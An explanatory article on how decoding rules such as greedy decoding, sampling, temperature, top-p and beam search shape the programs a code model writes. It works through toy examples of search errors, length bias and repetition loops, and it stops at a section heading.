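# Beam search in code generation, and how decoding affects what a code model is seen to do

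## How a code model turns probabilities into a program

A code model is a large language model, a neural network trained on a lot of text, that people use to write software. It outputs probabilities for the next piece of a program, and a separate procedure, the decoding rule, uses them to build the program piece by piece. Beam search is a decoding rule that keeps several unfinished programs at once and looks for the program with the highest total probability. Other rules take the most probable piece every time or pick pieces at random. The same model can therefore write different programs under different rules, which matters when measuring how well it codes, how often its code is insecure or what it has memorised.

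### From tokens to a whole program

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a symbol; in Python code, `return` might be one token and `==` another. The model's vocabulary is the list of all the tokens available to it, and has between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand entries. Given the text so far, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. This gives positive numbers that add up to one, which form the next-token distribution.

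Suppose that the text so far is the start of a function that should report whether a number is even:

```python
def is_even(n):
    return
```

Suppose also (all the numbers in this example are invented) that the next-token distribution gives `n` a probability of 0.6 and `not` a probability of 0.4. If the next token is `n`, the network runs again on the longer text and gives a new distribution, say 0.9 for `%`, the remainder operator, and 0.1 for `&`, which here picks out the last binary digit. The process goes on until the program is complete. The probability of the complete program, its sequence probability, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

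P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the output. With a few more invented probabilities, the toy model can write six programs. The table leaves out factors equal to 1.

| What follows `return` | Product | Sequence probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `n % 2 == 0` | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.432 | correct |
| `not n % 2` | 0.4 × 0.75 | 0.300 | correct |
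| `n % 2` | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.108 | inverted |
| `not n & 1` | 0.4 × 0.25 | 0.100 | correct |
| `n & 1 == 0` | 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.030 | correct |
| `n & 1` | 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.030 | inverted |

The two inverted programs return 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. Python treats 1 as true and 0 as false, so both programs give the wrong answer every time.

No such table exists for a real model. Aboulalaâ (2026) calculates in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of a hundred tokens. Softmax gives each of them a probability above zero. In *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) describe the possibilities as a tree in which each node is an unfinished text, each branch adds one token, and a path from the root to a finished leaf is one output.

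In practice, software adds the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, because the product can be too small to store. A program of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a sequence probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, which a 32-bit floating-point number rounds to zero. Its natural logarithm is about −105, which the same format can store. The ranking of programs stays the same, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms and a larger probability always has a larger logarithm.

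The vocabulary also contains a special end token, and the network gives it a probability at each step like any other token. In the example, the 0.2 in the third row is the probability that the program ends right after `n % 2`, where the correct version continues with `== 0`. Generation stops when the end token comes up or when the output reaches a time or length limit set by the user. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) presents this loop as the standard baseline for writing code with a language model. Many users also add a stop string, a piece of text at which the surrounding software cuts off the output. For a task that asks for one Python function, the start of a second `def` is a natural choice. A length limit can also cut off a correct program in the middle of a line, leaving code that does not run.

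### The decoding rule

A further step, decoding, selects a program from these probabilities. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), defines decoding as the procedures that turn a model's output distributions into output sequences at the time of use, and distinguishes it from training. Aboulalaâ also stresses that the model supplies a whole distribution and no "best" word, and that picking a word is a separate decision. A user can therefore change the decoding rule between runs without changing the model's parameters.

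The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. If `p` is an array that holds the next-token distribution, one line of Python does it:

```python
token = p.argmax()
```

In the example, greedy decoding writes `n`, then `%`, `2`, `==` and `0`, and it writes the same thing on every run (leaving aside small numerical differences between computers). A token that is second best now may lead to a more probable program overall, but greedy decoding considers only the next token and will never find that program. Beam search is an attempt to fix this.

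Plain sampling draws the next token at random, each with its own probability:

```python
token = rng.choice(len(p), p=p)
```

Aboulalaâ pictures a line of length one, cut into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability. A dart lands on the line at random, and the piece it hits gives the next token. The most probable token has the longest piece, but the dart often lands on another. Each draw is conditional on the tokens already drawn, so the chance of producing a given program is exactly its sequence probability. Over many runs, `n % 2 == 0` would make up about 43% of the outputs. No other common rule reproduces the model's distribution, so Aboulalaâ recommends plain sampling to anyone who wants to study the model itself.

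It is a poor way to get usable text, though. A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that make no sense at a given point. Each is very improbable, but Aboulalaâ puts their combined probability at typically a few per cent. If it is 3% at each step, an output of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one such token, and everything after it has to build on the mistake. In code, a single wrong token may be enough to stop the program from running.

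One remedy is to reshape the distribution before drawing from it. Temperature, written T, divides every logit by a constant before softmax. With z(v) for the logit of token v and a sum that runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary, the formula, which *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) gives in this form apart from the notation, is

P(v; T) = exp(z(v) / T) / Σ exp(z(u) / T)

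and in code, with `z` for the array of logits:

```python
p = softmax(z / T)
```

Applying a temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Lower temperatures sharpen the distribution, making probable tokens more probable, and higher ones flatten it. After `n % 2`, for example, the toy model gives 0.8 to `==` and 0.2 to the end token. The end token's probability falls to about 0.06 at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to about 0.33 at a temperature of 2. The formula is undefined at a temperature of 0, but as T approaches 0 the most probable token's probability approaches 1, so people use "temperature 0" to mean greedy decoding.

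However low the temperature, as long as it stays above 0 it leaves every token some chance. Truncation removes the improbable ones altogether. Top-k sampling, which *IntentCoding* (2026) credits to Fan and colleagues (2018), keeps the k most probable tokens. If `order` lists the tokens from most to least probable, the line is

```python
p[order[k:]] = 0
```

after which the software rescales the surviving probabilities to add up to one and draws from them. The trouble is that k is fixed while the distribution changes from step to step. After `for i in range` almost nothing but an opening bracket is sensible, and a k of 50 lets in 49 poor candidates. At the start of a new variable name there may be hundreds of reasonable tokens, and the same k throws most of them away.

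Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, adapts to this. Holtzman and colleagues proposed it in 2020. It starts from the most probable token and keeps adding the next one until the running total reaches or exceeds a threshold p, typically between 0.9 and 0.95. The line below removes each token for which the tokens ahead of it have already reached the threshold:

```python
p[order[p[order].cumsum() - p[order] >= top_p]] = 0
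```

Where the model is nearly certain, one or two tokens survive, and where it is unsure many do.

Users often combine these adjustments, conventionally applying temperature first, then top-k, then top-p. According to Aboulalaâ, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, reports a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p threshold of 0.95. Some rules are specific to code. *IntentCoding* describes AdapT sampling, which raises the temperature at tokens that are hard to predict, such as the first token of a block, and lowers it at tokens that are easy to predict.

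### One program and one behaviour

People who test code models usually want to know whether a program works or contains a certain flaw, and seldom care about its exact text. Many different texts can work, or contain the same flaw, because the number of possible texts grows much faster than the number of things they can do. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), a study of program synthesis, found this pattern in small arithmetic programs, where the number of valid programs grows exponentially with the permitted size and far exceeds the number of distinct functions they compute.

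A model has to divide its probability among all these versions. This is known as program aliasing, a term used in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026). In *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025) point out that if two programs differ in wording but do the same thing, and each has a probability of 30%, then their shared behavior has a probability of 60%. A measure based on single texts would give only 30%.

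Behaviour probability is the probability that a model's output has a given property. For a fixed prompt, *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) formally defines it as the sum of the sequence probabilities of all the complete outputs that pass a yes-or-no check for the property. The check can be a text search, a set of tests or a tool that looks for insecure patterns, and two programs may share a flaw while differing in everything else. In the toy model, the behaviour probability of a correct function is 0.862, twice that of the most probable single program, and the behaviour probability of the inverted answer is 0.108 + 0.030 = 0.138.

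For a real model the sum has too many terms to compute, so the usual substitute is to draw programs by plain sampling and count. A hundred draws from the toy model would give an estimate of about 14%, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Testing for equivalence adds its own error. No general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs do the same thing on every input, so Ravuri and Amarasinghe run them on test inputs and treat them as equivalent when all the outputs agree. If two programs differ on 5% of inputs, a hundred random tests will miss the difference about 0.6% of the time, but they will usually miss a difference that appears only on some very rare input.

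Wadhwa and colleagues define their sum over the raw distribution, at temperature 1, and state that their guarantees do not carry over to other decoding rules. The toy model makes the reason plain. These are the shares of inverted functions that it would write under five rules:

| Decoding rule | Inverted functions |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0% |
| Top-p sampling, threshold 0.7 | 0% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 4.4% |
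| Plain sampling | 13.8% |
| Sampling at temperature 2 | 20.6% |

An evaluator who used only greedy decoding would never see the model make this mistake, while one who sampled at temperature 2 would see it one time in five. Greedy decoding can also overstate how often the model makes the mistake. If the end token after `n % 2` had a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.2, greedy decoding would write the inverted function on every run, although the behaviour probability would be only about 35%.

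*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) makes a similar distinction formally, using one quantity for whether a model's state admits an output with some property and another for the probability that the decoder emits one. An evaluator normally observes only the second. For `is_even`, a few lines of arithmetic can separate the model's contribution from the decoding rule's, because the whole distribution fits in a table. With a real model, the evaluator has only a sample of outputs and, at best, a record of the settings that produced them.

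## How beam search works, step by step

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable program, and there are far too many programs to compare them all. Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) note in *Diverse Beam Search* that finding the most probable one is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Beam search is a compromise that carries forward k unfinished programs. These programs form the beam, and k is the beam width.

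### The algorithm

In pseudocode close to Python, a common version looks like this:

```python
def beam_search(prompt, k, max_tokens):
    beam = [(prompt, 0.0)]    # unfinished programs, log probabilities
    finished = []
    for step in range(max_tokens):
        candidates = []
        for text, score in beam:
            for token, p in next_token_distribution(text):
                candidates.append((text + token, score + log(p)))
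        beam = []
        for text, score in best_first(candidates):
            if text.endswith(END):
                finished.append((text, score))
            else:
                beam.append((text, score))
            if len(finished) == k:
                return best(finished)
            if len(beam) == k:
                break
    return best(finished)
```

Each pass through the outer loop adds one token to every program in the beam. The search extends each program with every token in the vocabulary and adds the logarithm of the token's probability to the program's score. It then goes through the candidates from best to worst and keeps the first k unfinished ones. This step is called pruning, and a program dropped here cannot return to the beam. A candidate that ends with the end token goes onto a separate list if the search reaches it before the beam is full. The search stops when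 that list holds k programs or when the output reaches the length limit. If no program has finished by then, the software has to return an unfinished one or nothing.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width k of 5, the inner loops produce 250,000 candidates at each step. Only k candidates survive, so no program needs to contribute more than its k best extensions. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) therefore defines beam search with k × k candidates per step, or 25 in this case. Software that sets finished programs aside typically takes the best 2k candidates overall. Each of the k programs has only one extension that ends it, so at least k of the 2k are unfinished and can fill the next beam.

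Running the network takes most of the computation. For each token, greedy decoding runs it on one text and beam search of width k runs it on k texts, so a program of 100 tokens takes 100 evaluations with greedy decoding and nearly 500 with beam search at width 5. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* describes the extra computation as a constant factor of k. The waiting time often grows by less, because a graphics processor can evaluate several texts together. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) cites a comparison in which widths of 5 to 10 gave the best translations. At width 1, beam search keeps only the best extension of a single program, which is the same as greedy decoding.

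Temperature and truncation change the model's next-token distribution, and the software then samples from the changed distribution. Beam search works differently, as *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* also points out. Whether it keeps a token depends on the other programs in the beam, so no adjusted next-token distribution can reproduce its results.

### A worked example: a database query

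Suppose that a model is completing a line of Python that looks up a user by name:

```python
cursor.execute(
```

In this example, the model can start in three ways, with invented probabilities. Opening A, `f"SELECT`, has probability 0.5 and leads to a query with the user's text pasted straight into it. This is insecure because someone can change what the query does by typing database commands into the name field, an attack called SQL injection. Opening B, `"SELECT`, has probability 0.4 and leads to a parameterised query, which passes the user's text to the database separately, as data. Opening C, `"DROP`, has probability 0.1 and begins a command that deletes the table.

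To keep the tree small, treat each opening as one token and the rest of the line as another, after which the program always ends. The rest of the line can take several forms, which differ in spelling but not in what they do:

| Program | What it does | Product | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | insecure lookup | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.20 |
| A2 | insecure lookup | 0.5 × 0.32 | 0.16 |
| A3 | insecure lookup | 0.5 × 0.28 | 0.14 |
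| B1 | secure lookup | 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.36 |
| B2 | secure lookup | 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.04 |
| C1 | deletes the table | 0.1 × 1 | 0.10 |

Greedy decoding first picks A, which has the highest probability at that step (0.5), and then picks the most probable spelling of A. It returns A1, an insecure program with a sequence probability of 0.20.

Beam search with a width of 2 keeps A and B after the first token and drops C. Extending A and B gives five candidates, and the best two are B1, with probability 0.36, and A1, with probability 0.20. The software adds logarithms of probabilities, which gives B1 a score of about −1.02 and A1 a score of about −1.61. Both programs then end, and the search returns B1, which is secure. B1 is also the mode, the output with the highest sequence probability.

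Greedy decoding and beam search disagree because the model divides the probability of A among three spellings and puts nearly all the probability of B on one. Counting all spellings, the insecure lookup is still more probable than the secure one, at 0.5 against 0.4. In a hundred runs, greedy decoding would write the insecure lookup every time and beam search never would. Plain sampling would write the insecure lookup about fifty times, the secure lookup about forty times, and code that deletes a table about ten times.

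Beam search can also return its whole final list instead of the best program alone. Here is that list at each width:

| Beam width | Final list, most probable first |
|---|---|
| 1 | A1 |
| 2 | B1, A1 |
| 3 | B1, A1, A2 |
| 4 | B1, A1, A2, A3 |
| 5 | B1, A1, A2, A3, C1 |

C survives the first pruning from width 3 upwards, but C1 reaches the final list only at width 5, because four other programs are more probable. The proportion of programs in the list that show a behaviour also doesn't reliably indicate how often the model produces it. At width 4, three of the four programs are insecure and none deletes the table, but the model has a 50% probability of writing an insecure program and a 10% probability of writing one that deletes the table.

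### Search errors

A width of 2 was enough to find the mode in the database example, but it isn't always. Suppose there are three possible first tokens, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the most probable continuation of each has a probability of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. The most probable programs starting with each token then have sequence probabilities of 0.12, 0.105 and 0.225. A search of width 2 drops the third token at the first step and returns the program at 0.12, while a search of width 3 keeps that token and finds the program at 0.225, which is nearly twice as probable. Missing the most probable program in this way is called a search error.

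Sometimes the probabilities seen during the search are enough to prove that it made no such error. Each new token multiplies the sequence probability by at most 1, so a finished program is never more probable than any of its beginnings. In the database example, the search of width 2 dropped nothing with a probability above 0.16, so no program it dropped could have been more probable than B1, at 0.36. In the example with the search error, it dropped a beginning at 0.25 and returned a program at 0.12, so a program with the dropped beginning could have been more probable. For real programs, the proof is almost always unavailable, because a complete program of a hundred tokens is usually far less probable than the short beginnings that the search dropped early on. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019) presents an exact search for translation models that can be used to check beam search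 against the true mode, but says that exact search may not be practical.

A wider beam usually finds a more probable program, but it can also find a less probable one. Suppose the first token is X with a probability of 0.5 or Y with a probability of 0.45. The best second token after X has a probability of 0.4, which brings the total to 0.20, and the program then ends with a probability of 1. Y can be followed by either of two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, which brings each total to 0.225, but any third token then has a probability of at most 0.3. Greedy decoding follows X and returns a program with a probability of 0.20. A beam search of width 2 keeps both X and Y at the first token. At the second token, it keeps the two sequences that start with Y and drops those that start with X, because 0.225 is higher than 0.20. It then returns a program with a probability of at most 0.0675.

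In these cases, beam search fails to find the most probable program. Even the most probable program isn't necessarily a good one. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017) found that very wide beams made translations worse.

### When the search stops

Two implementations of beam search can return different outputs from the same model at the same width because they stop at different times. The version in the pseudocode stops as soon as k programs have finished. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search*, call this version "first come, first served" and found it in two popular libraries, Hugging Face Transformers and fairseq. Much of the research literature assumes what they call the vanilla version, in which finished programs stay in the beam and compete with unfinished ones until every program in the beam has finished.

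Suppose the width is 2 and the best candidates at some step are an unfinished program at 0.30 and two finished ones at 0.05 and 0.04. The first-come version now has two finished programs, so it stops and returns the one at 0.05. It discards the unfinished program, which may have been about to end at 0.29. The vanilla version keeps the programs at 0.30 and 0.05 and continues searching.

Kasai and colleagues ran both versions on the same translation and summarisation models. On short news summaries, scored by their overlap with summaries people had written, the first-come version got 34.4, greedy decoding 34.3 and the vanilla version 33.1. The stopping rule therefore determined whether beam search was slightly better than greedy decoding or clearly worse. In translation from English to Polish, the vanilla version did better, scoring 52.7 on an automatic quality measure against 52.1 for the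 first-come version. Kasai and colleagues also added a "patience factor", which makes the search wait for more or fewer than k finished outputs. Waiting for twice as many helped translation, and waiting for half as many helped summarisation. They did not test code, so the size of the effect there is unknown. But a code evaluation that reports only "beam search, width 5" has the same ambiguity, because it leaves the stopping rule unspecified.

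Other stopping rules exist. *A Generalized Formalism of Auto-Regressive Decoding for Speech Processing* (2026) treats the stopping test as dependent on the model, and gives the example of a search that stops as soon as any candidate produces an end token. Under the stricter rules, if the end token never ranks high enough to survive pruning, the programs in the beam keep growing until they reach the length limit.

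### Comparing programs of different lengths

Beam search compares finished programs of different lengths, and the sequence probability favours the short ones. Every token adds a negative number to the score (or zero, if the model is certain), so a longer program tends to score lower even if each of its tokens is quite probable. In code, a program might lose to a shorter one because it includes the lines that handle an empty list. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), which describes a production system built on beam search, gives this bias towards short outputs as the reason for correcting the score for length.

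The simplest correction is length normalisation, which divides the log probability by the number of tokens, m:

score = log P(y | x) / m

Suppose a 5-token program has a sequence probability of 0.01 and a 10-token program has one of 0.005. Without the length correction, the shorter program ranks higher because it is twice as probable. Their log probabilities are −4.61 and −5.30. Dividing these by the programs' lengths gives −0.92 and −0.53, so the longer program now ranks higher. These scores correspond to geometric mean probabilities per token of about 0.40 and 0.59.

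Dividing by the full length can be too strong a correction, so Google's system has a setting, α, to adjust it. Murray and Chiang (2018) give the formula in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*:

score = log P(y | x) / ((5 + m)^α / (5 + 1)^α)

An α of 0 switches the correction off, and a larger α helps longer outputs more. For the two programs above, the longer one takes the lead when α exceeds about 0.35. Another correction adds a fixed reward γ for each token:

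score = log P(y | x) + γm

Here the longer program scores higher if γ is greater than about 0.14. Murray and Chiang prefer this version, partly because it is easy to apply to unfinished outputs and partly because they can learn γ from a small set of examples. In their tests on a Russian–English translation system, translations produced without a correction averaged 0.90 times the length of the reference translations at a beam width of 10, and only 0.31 times at a width of 1,000. With a learned reward for each word, the ratios were 0.98 and 1.02. Plain length normalisation did almost as well, with 0.96 and 1.02.

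In the pseudocode's version of beam search, length normalisation affects only the final choice. All the unfinished programs in the beam have the same number of tokens, so dividing their scores by that number doesn't change their order. In the vanilla version, normalisation can also affect pruning, because that version ranks finished programs against longer unfinished ones.

Either way, the search no longer looks for the most probable program. In the example, it returns the program with probability 0.005 instead of the one with probability 0.01. Murray and Chiang argue that such corrections actually change the model, though they appear to change only the search. The length setting therefore matters as much as the beam width when trying to find a model's most probable program.

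### Variants that return more varied programs

The programs in a beam tend to be near-duplicates. Vijayakumar and colleagues explain that most finished outputs usually share a single high-scoring beginning and differ only slightly towards the end. In code, they might differ only in the name of a variable. This wastes computation and makes the list less useful for seeing what else the model might write.

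Diverse beam search divides the beam into groups that take turns at each step. The first group runs an ordinary beam search. Each later group does the same, but with a penalty on the score of any candidate that resembles what the earlier groups have chosen. The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount, λ, from a candidate's score each time an earlier group has used the same token at that step. With only one group, the method is ordinary beam search. It explores most widely with as many groups as programs in the beam. The method is deterministic, so it returns the same list on every run.

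In the database example, with three groups of one program each, the first group opens with A. If λ is 0.5, the second group opens with B, because B scores better than A with its penalty. In the third group, A and B are both penalised and C is not, but A still scores best. The final list is A1, B1 and A2, the same three programs that ordinary beam search finds at width 3. The third group opens with C only when λ exceeds about 1.6, and then the deleted table appears at width 3 instead of width 5. Vijayakumar and colleagues found that values between 0.2 and 0.8 worked well for most of their tasks (captions, translations and questions about images), and that much higher values could produce ungrammatical text. So a penalty strong enough to bring an improbable program into the list may also distort the other programs.

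Stochastic beam search brings in chance, and does so in a way that respects the model's probabilities. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) proposed it in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them*. It rests on a fact about random numbers. Take the log probability of every possible program, add a random number of a particular kind (known as Gumbel noise) to each, and pick the program with the highest total:

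```python
noisy_score = log_p - log(-log(rng.random()))
```

The chance of picking a given program this way is exactly its sequence probability. Picking the k highest totals gives k different programs, with the same chances as sampling without replacement, which means drawing programs one at a time and removing each from the pool after it is drawn.

There are too many possible programs to list them all and add noise to each, so Kool and colleagues add it while the tree grows. They define the noisy score of an unfinished program as the highest noisy score among all its possible completions. Starting from the prompt, the algorithm draws noisy scores for the extensions of each program and adjusts them so that the best extension has the same noisy score as the program it came from. It then keeps the k highest, as in ordinary beam search. No completion can score higher than the unfinished program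 it started from, and the best completion always scores the same, so pruning never loses any of the k complete programs with the highest noisy scores. The amount of computation grows in proportion to k, as it does in ordinary beam search.

Beam sampling is a simpler way to add randomness. At each step it draws the k survivors at random, according to their probabilities, instead of keeping the k best as ordinary beam search does. Kool and colleagues discuss it as a naive alternative and point out that an improbable beginning must survive a new, independent draw at every step, so the method produces improbable programs much less often than the model's own probabilities imply. Stochastic beam search avoids this problem because a beginning that got a high random number keeps it in later steps.

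The difference shows up even in the two steps of the database example. These are the chances that C1, the program that deletes the table, is among two programs obtained by each method:

| Method | Chance that C1 is among two programs |
|---|---|
| Beam search, width 2 | 0% |
| Diverse beam search, two groups | 0% |
| Beam sampling, width 2 | 14% |
| Two runs of plain sampling | 19% |
| Stochastic beam search, width 2 | 22% |

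Stochastic beam search has an advantage over plain sampling because it never returns the same program twice in a single run. Its known probabilities also make it possible to estimate averages over everything the model might write, if each program is weighted correctly. Ordinary beam search does not allow such estimates because it returns the same programs every time.

### From speech recognition to code

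Bruce Lowerre described an early form of beam search in his 1976 thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*. Harpy came out of a comparison of two earlier speech recognisers at Carnegie Mellon University, Hearsay-I and Dragon. It stored knowledge about speech as a network of states and followed only a few of the best paths through that network in parallel. The name "beam search" was in use by 1977.

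Beam search later became a standard method in machine translation, where the aim is usually a single good sentence. Google's 2016 system combined it with length normalisation and a bonus for translations that covered the whole source sentence. Researchers then applied the same translation methods to code. KC and Morrison (2023), in *Neural Machine Translation for Code Generation*, survey systems that translate descriptions into programs, machine code into source code and faulty code into corrected code.

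Code has an advantage over translation because a computer can run each candidate. In program synthesis, the task is often to write a program from a few examples of its input and output, such as "Mason Smith" becoming "Smith M". *Latent Programmer* (Hong, Dohan and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure, in which beam search lists programs in order of probability and the system returns the first one that reproduces all the examples. A wider beam gives the system more programs to try, and the accuracy of one of the paper's baseline models rose from 45% at width 1 to 49% at width 10. The paper's own system splits the beam in two, searching first for short plans and then for several programs that follow each plan. In *ExeDec* (Shi, Hong and colleagues, 2023), the search runs each part of a program before writing the next, so it can discard a candidate whose output is already wrong.

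Research on software repair and testing also came to rely on ranked lists. Mastropaolo, Scalabrino and colleagues (2021) review several such systems in *Studying the Usage of Text-To-Text Transfer Transformer to Support Code-Related Tasks*. One, SequenceR, proposes replacements for faulty lines, and it fixed 950 of 4,711 bugs. Another, ATLAS, writes the assertion, the line at the end of a software test that checks the result. Its first suggestion exactly matched the developer's assertion in 31% of cases, and one of its first five did in 50%. In nearly a fifth of cases, then, the model produced the developer's assertion but ranked at least one other above it.

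## Why the most probable program can be unusual or wrong

The case for beam search in code generation rests on a short argument:

1. A code model gives better programs higher probability.
2. Beam search finds more probable programs than greedy decoding or sampling does.
3. Therefore beam search finds better programs.

The second premise is usually true, despite search errors, but the first is less certain. Training pushes a model to give high probability to text that people have written. Aboulalaâ points out that nothing in the training objective refers to the world, so a high probability means that a text is typical, not that it is correct. The premise can also hold for most programs but fail for the most probable ones, which are the ones beam search looks for. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) cites a 2018 finding by Ott and colleagues that translation quality rose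 with probability up to a point and then fell.

### What exact search finds

*Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, distinguishes search errors from model errors. In a model error, the model gives a worse output a higher probability than a better one. The `is_even` example would have a model error if the end token after `n % 2` had a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.2. The inverted program `n % 2` would then be the mode, with a sequence probability of 0.324, compared with 0.300 for the most probable correct program, `not n % 2`.

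Measuring how often this happens in a real model requires finding the true mode. Stahlberg and Byrne did so for translation in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. Their algorithm first runs a beam search. It then explores the tree one branch at a time and abandons any partial translation that is already less probable than the best finished translation so far. At each point it tries the end token first, because finding a good finished translation early lets it abandon more branches.

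The experiment used an English-to-German translation model and 2,169 English news sentences. BLEU in the table measures overlap with a human translation, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Decoding rule | Search errors | Empty translations | Length relative to human translation | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.6% | 0% | 1.02 | 29.3 |
| Beam search, width 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 30.3 |
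| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 0.06 | 2.1 |

For just over half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the end token. Beam search produced usable translations because it failed to find these empty ones. Even with a beam width of 100, it missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of the sentences. Better models have the problem less often, but the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences with a larger and more carefully built model.

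When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out empty translations by requiring more than a quarter of the source sentence's length, many of the most probable translations were still far too short. But when they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 BLEU, against 37.0 for beam search, on the roughly half of the sentences where the computation was feasible. So the first premise held fairly well among translations of the right length, but failed when short and long translations were compared.

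*Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) gives one example, an exact list of a model's ten most probable translations of a sentence. The empty translation came first. The best translation had a relatively high probability but came tenth.

These experiments used translation models, and the size of the effect may differ in code. The closest equivalent to an empty translation would be a function whose body contains only `pass`, the Python statement that does nothing.

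### How little of the distribution the mode can represent

In the database-query example, the most probable program is secure and has a probability of 36%, but the model writes insecure queries more often than secure ones, so that program is a poor summary of what the model usually writes.

In longer programs, the mode has a much smaller share of the probability. Aboulalaâ compares this to tossing a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but it comes up about once in 38,000 attempts, and most sequences contain around ten tails. Similarly, a program might involve 100 independent choices, such as the name of a loop variable, where the model picks the most common option 90% of the time. The mode contains the most common option in every place, but almost every program the model writes under plain sampling differs from the mode in several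 places.

Eikema and Aziz measured how widely real models spread their probability across different outputs. They trained translation models between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala. For each sentence, they drew 1,000 translations by plain sampling and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On text like the training data, these covered between 16% and 58% of the total probability on average, depending on the language pair. On separate test sets, they covered 7% to 9% for German and less than 1% for Nepali and Sinhala, which had far less training data. For many sentences, all 1,000 translations were different.

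They also checked whether beam search's output ever appeared among the thousand samples drawn for each sentence. It did for 44% to 49% of the German test sentences, but for only 5% to 8% of those in the other two languages. The empty translation was rare too. It appeared for between 3% and 33% of the test sentences, and then only about once in the thousand samples. Stahlberg and Byrne's result is compatible with this, because the most probable output can still have a probability of only one in a thousand.

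Eikema and Aziz conclude that people should judge a model by its whole distribution and should not choose outputs by looking for the mode. But on METEOR, another measure of overlap with human translations, beam search averaged 28.6 across their test sets and a single random sample averaged 22.4. The unusual output scored better than the typical one, at least with the beam width and length settings practitioners normally use.

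Their alternative is minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws a set of samples and returns the one most similar, on average, to the others. With 30 samples it scored 28.8, about the same as beam search. It did better for Nepali and Sinhala and worse for German. This method is unlikely to choose an empty translation, because an empty translation resembles none of the other samples.

The result depends on what counts as similar. If only identical texts count, the rule picks the most probable program, which in the database example is the secure lookup. If programs that do the same thing also count, the rule picks an insecure lookup, which is a worse program but more representative, because half of the probability is on programs that do what it does.

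### Why loops survive pruning

Beam search can also get stuck repeating itself. The model's next-token distribution depends on the text so far, so each repetition makes another more probable. Suppose a model is writing tests and has produced three `assert` lines of the same form. A fourth is now quite probable, and adding it makes a fifth even more probable. After a few more copies, each token of the next one may have a probability of 0.99.

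A useful continuation might have an average token probability of 0.95, which is high for new code. After 100 tokens, the loop's probability has fallen to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, of its starting value, and the useful continuation's has fallen to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. The loop is then about 60 times more probable, so pruning removes the useful program and keeps the loop. Even if starting the loop was 50 times less probable than continuing normally, the loop catches up after about 95 tokens. It has to stay in the beam until then, which is more likely with a wider beam.

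The usual length corrections make this worse. Length normalisation scores the loop at about −0.01 and the useful program at about −0.05, whatever their lengths. With a fixed reward per token, such as the earlier example's 0.14, each repeated token raises the score by about 0.13.

Sampling can also loop, but it can leave the loop by drawing a less probable token. If the token that continues the loop has probability 0.99 at each step, a sampled program has only a 37% chance of staying in the loop for 100 tokens. Greedy decoding stays in it until another token becomes more probable.

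*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, by Holtzman and colleagues, is the best-known demonstration. It showed that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, wrote repetitive text under beam search. According to Eikema and Aziz, the paper also found that beam search chose tokens with much higher probabilities than the tokens in human writing. Austin and colleagues later ran into repetitive loops when they used beam search to write code.

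Newer models still loop sometimes. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave hard competition maths problems to Qwen3 base models, which are trained only to continue text. Ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6 produced answers that ended in repetition 6.7% of the time. The models were small and wrote long answers of up to 8,192 tokens, so the rate may be quite different for larger models with further training, or for code. The arithmetic above applies to any model that gives repeated text a high enough probability. Wang and colleagues still list repetition as a weakness of beam search in their 2026 survey.

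### Why moderate widths can work

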